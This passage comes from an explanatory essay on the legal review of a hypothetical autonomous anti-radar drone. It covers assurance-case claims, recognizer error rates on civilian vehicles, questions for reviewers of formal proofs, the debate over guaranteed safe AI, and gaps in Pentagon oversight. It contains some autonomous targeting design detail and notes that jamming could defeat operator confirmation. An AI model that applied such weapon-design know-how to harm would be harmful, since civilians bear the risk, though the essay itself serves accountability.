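| | False signals will not shift its position by more than 30 meters | Judged | Where false signals are likely, choose a square with no town nearby |
| Obeys an abort | It begins to turn away within two seconds of receiving an order | Proved | None |
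| | A turn that begins 300 meters from the target misses by 100 meters | Measured | Treat an order in the last eight seconds as too late |
| | The radio link will work | Judged | Launch only if the attack would be lawful without an abort |
| Attacks only radars | It attacks only objects that the recognizer labels as radars | Proved | None |
| | The recognizer mislabels at most 2.9% of civilian vehicles, with 95% confidence | Measured | Allow at most two civilian vehicles in the square |
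| | Vehicles in the square resemble those in the test | Judged | Launch only in clear daylight, and not while civilians are fleeing |

The weapon flies 100 meters while it reacts and needs another 300 meters for the turn. At 50 meters per second, it covers those 400 meters in eight seconds.

Writing the case out shows that the third claim, "attacks only radars", is false, because the recognizer labeled 20 civilian vehicles as radars. The engineers have to replace it with a claim about how often the weapon attacks something else. If the recognizer mislabels civilian vehicles at the upper bound of 2.9%, the weapon attacks a civilian vehicle first on about 41% of flights with 40 such vehicles in the square, and on about 3% of flights with two. The reviewers must judge whether 3% is acceptable, since none of the proofs in the table can settle that question.

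They could instead require an operator to confirm each target. Just Security describes a similar arrangement for the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Under the Pentagon's definitions, requiring confirmation could make the example weapon semi-autonomous rather than autonomous. It would also make the radio link essential, so an enemy could stop every attack by jamming it.

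A condition helps only if somebody can check it in the field. To enforce the limit of two vehicles, the commander needs a current traffic count, and a third car may drive in after launch. Conditions can also keep a weapon from being used. If four independent conditions each hold 70% of the time, the commander is allowed to launch only 24% of the time, and will probably press the reviewers to relax the conditions.

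Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The armed forces would then have to set any limits beyond what the law requires, so American reviewers may have to set conditions that a supplier might once have set.

Even if all three claims held, they wouldn't show that an attack was lawful. The table has no entry for a clinic beside the radar or a crew trying to surrender. The reviewers have to add claims about such cases, since the engineers may never have thought of them.

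Assurance cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser had failed to check the work properly.

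### The reviewer's questions

A lawyer can learn a good deal about any proof by asking six questions. For the boundary proof, the answers might be:

| Question | A good answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did you prove? | The weapon's position stays inside the square | The controller always commands a turn near the edge |
| Over which inputs? | Every recoverable starting state and every command the neural controller could give | A representative set of flights |
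| For which weights? | Any weights in the flight controller, because the monitor checks every command | The version we had in March |
| By which tool? | A named, sound verifier, with its version and its treatment of rounding | Leading verification software |
| Under which assumptions? | Wind up to 10 meters per second, position errors up to 30 meters, a 45-degree bank and a half-second switch | Normal operating conditions |
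| Who checked it? | A government laboratory, with its own proof checker | Our verification team |

A claim that a proof about the recognizer holds for any weights would not be believable. The engineers should give a checksum of the verified file, and inspectors should compare it with the checksum of the file in the delivered weapons. This would also support the White House memorandum's rule that no company may materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

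The reviewers can also ask the engineers to run the verifier on a claim that everyone knows is false, which gives a result a lawyer can understand without mathematics. For example, the claim could be that the weapon stays inside a 10-kilometer square for half an hour in a wind of 60 meters per second. That wind is faster than the weapon flies, so the weapon would drift at least 18 kilometers in that time whatever its controller did. If the tool still reports "proved", it isn't taking the wind into account.

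*Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence*, a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists 16 matters for reviewers to consider. It does not state the organization's official position. One matter is whether software may use proxies for legally relevant characteristics. The radar score is such a proxy, for "military objective". Another is "normative inversion", in which software treats everyone as a target by default, reversing the presumption that people are civilians. Reviewers could ask the engineers to prove that the weapon does not fire when the recognizer returns no answer.

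### A misleading summary and an accurate one

Senior officials may read only one sentence about the evidence, and a contractor might offer them this one:

> Mathematical proof confirms that the weapon can engage only military targets.

The engineers proved a rule about labels, and the sentence turns it into a fact about targets. It also leaves out every assumption. An accurate version is longer:

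> If the listed assumptions hold, including winds of up to 10 meters per second and position errors of up to 30 meters, the weapon stays inside its square (proved). It attacks only objects that version 3 of its recognizer labels as radars (proved). In clear daylight, that version mislabeled 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as radars (measured).

An official who reads the second version will probably ask about the 20 vehicles, which is the right question.

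### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose quantitative guarantees for high-risk AI systems in general. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how a system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence where a failure could be catastrophic.

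In the later paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues try to avoid depending on one world model. They weight many theories of the world by how well each explains the data, and judge an action by a cautious theory that is still plausible. The example weapon would then hold fire if an image could plausibly show a bus. But the resulting bound on harm depends on the true theory being among those considered, and a weapon may encounter a vehicle that none of its theories includes.

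In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, while the harm happens in a physical world too complicated to model and measure in enough detail. He expects engineers to get, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He adds that these guarantees are hard to carry over from one physical system to another, because somebody has to keep inspecting each system to confirm that it still matches the proof. A force with 1,000 copies of the example weapon would have to inspect 1,000 cameras, radios and sets of wings.

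The disagreement depends on whether anyone can write a world model whose errors stay within known limits. Engineers mostly can for the boundary claim, because test flights show how far the weapon departs from its equations of motion. False navigation signals are the main exception. For distinction, the world model would have to describe everything that might drive through the square and how each thing would look to the camera, so Dickson's objection is decisive there, at least for now.

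Reviewers can use the structure that Dalrymple and colleagues propose without accepting the word "guaranteed". The structure requires a contractor to write down its world model, so a lawyer can ask why, for example, the model contains no school buses.

### Secrecy and the shortage of independent checkers

Outsiders can rarely tell how well reviewers do this work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review. Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons for secrecy, but says secrecy can make reviews uneven and raise doubts about whether states conduct them at all. France has suggested that states exchange information about their procedures and define best practices together. States could share a list of questions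 like the one above without revealing anything about a weapon.

A state that buys the example weapon abroad and has to review it needs the recognizer's weights to check a proof about the recognizer, but the seller may refuse to disclose them. The boundary proof is easier to share because it doesn't depend on the flight controller's weights, though it reveals how the weapon maneuvers.

Other states or a court may also examine the evidence after an attack. The ICRC's blog post notes that, according to the rapporteur of the committee that drafted Article 36, a state's finding that its weapon is lawful is not binding internationally. The post therefore asks whether investigators could reconstruct what the software received, did and depended on. Reviewers could require the example weapon to transmit its last images and its recognizer's version number before impact.

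The United States also has too few people to check the evidence. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one fast-track route, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found workforce and collaboration problems in the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledged projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

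Proof certificates could relieve part of this shortage, because a small program can check one without an expert's help. But this check doesn't show whether the engineers proved the right property, so someone who doesn't work for the contractor still has to read the specification.
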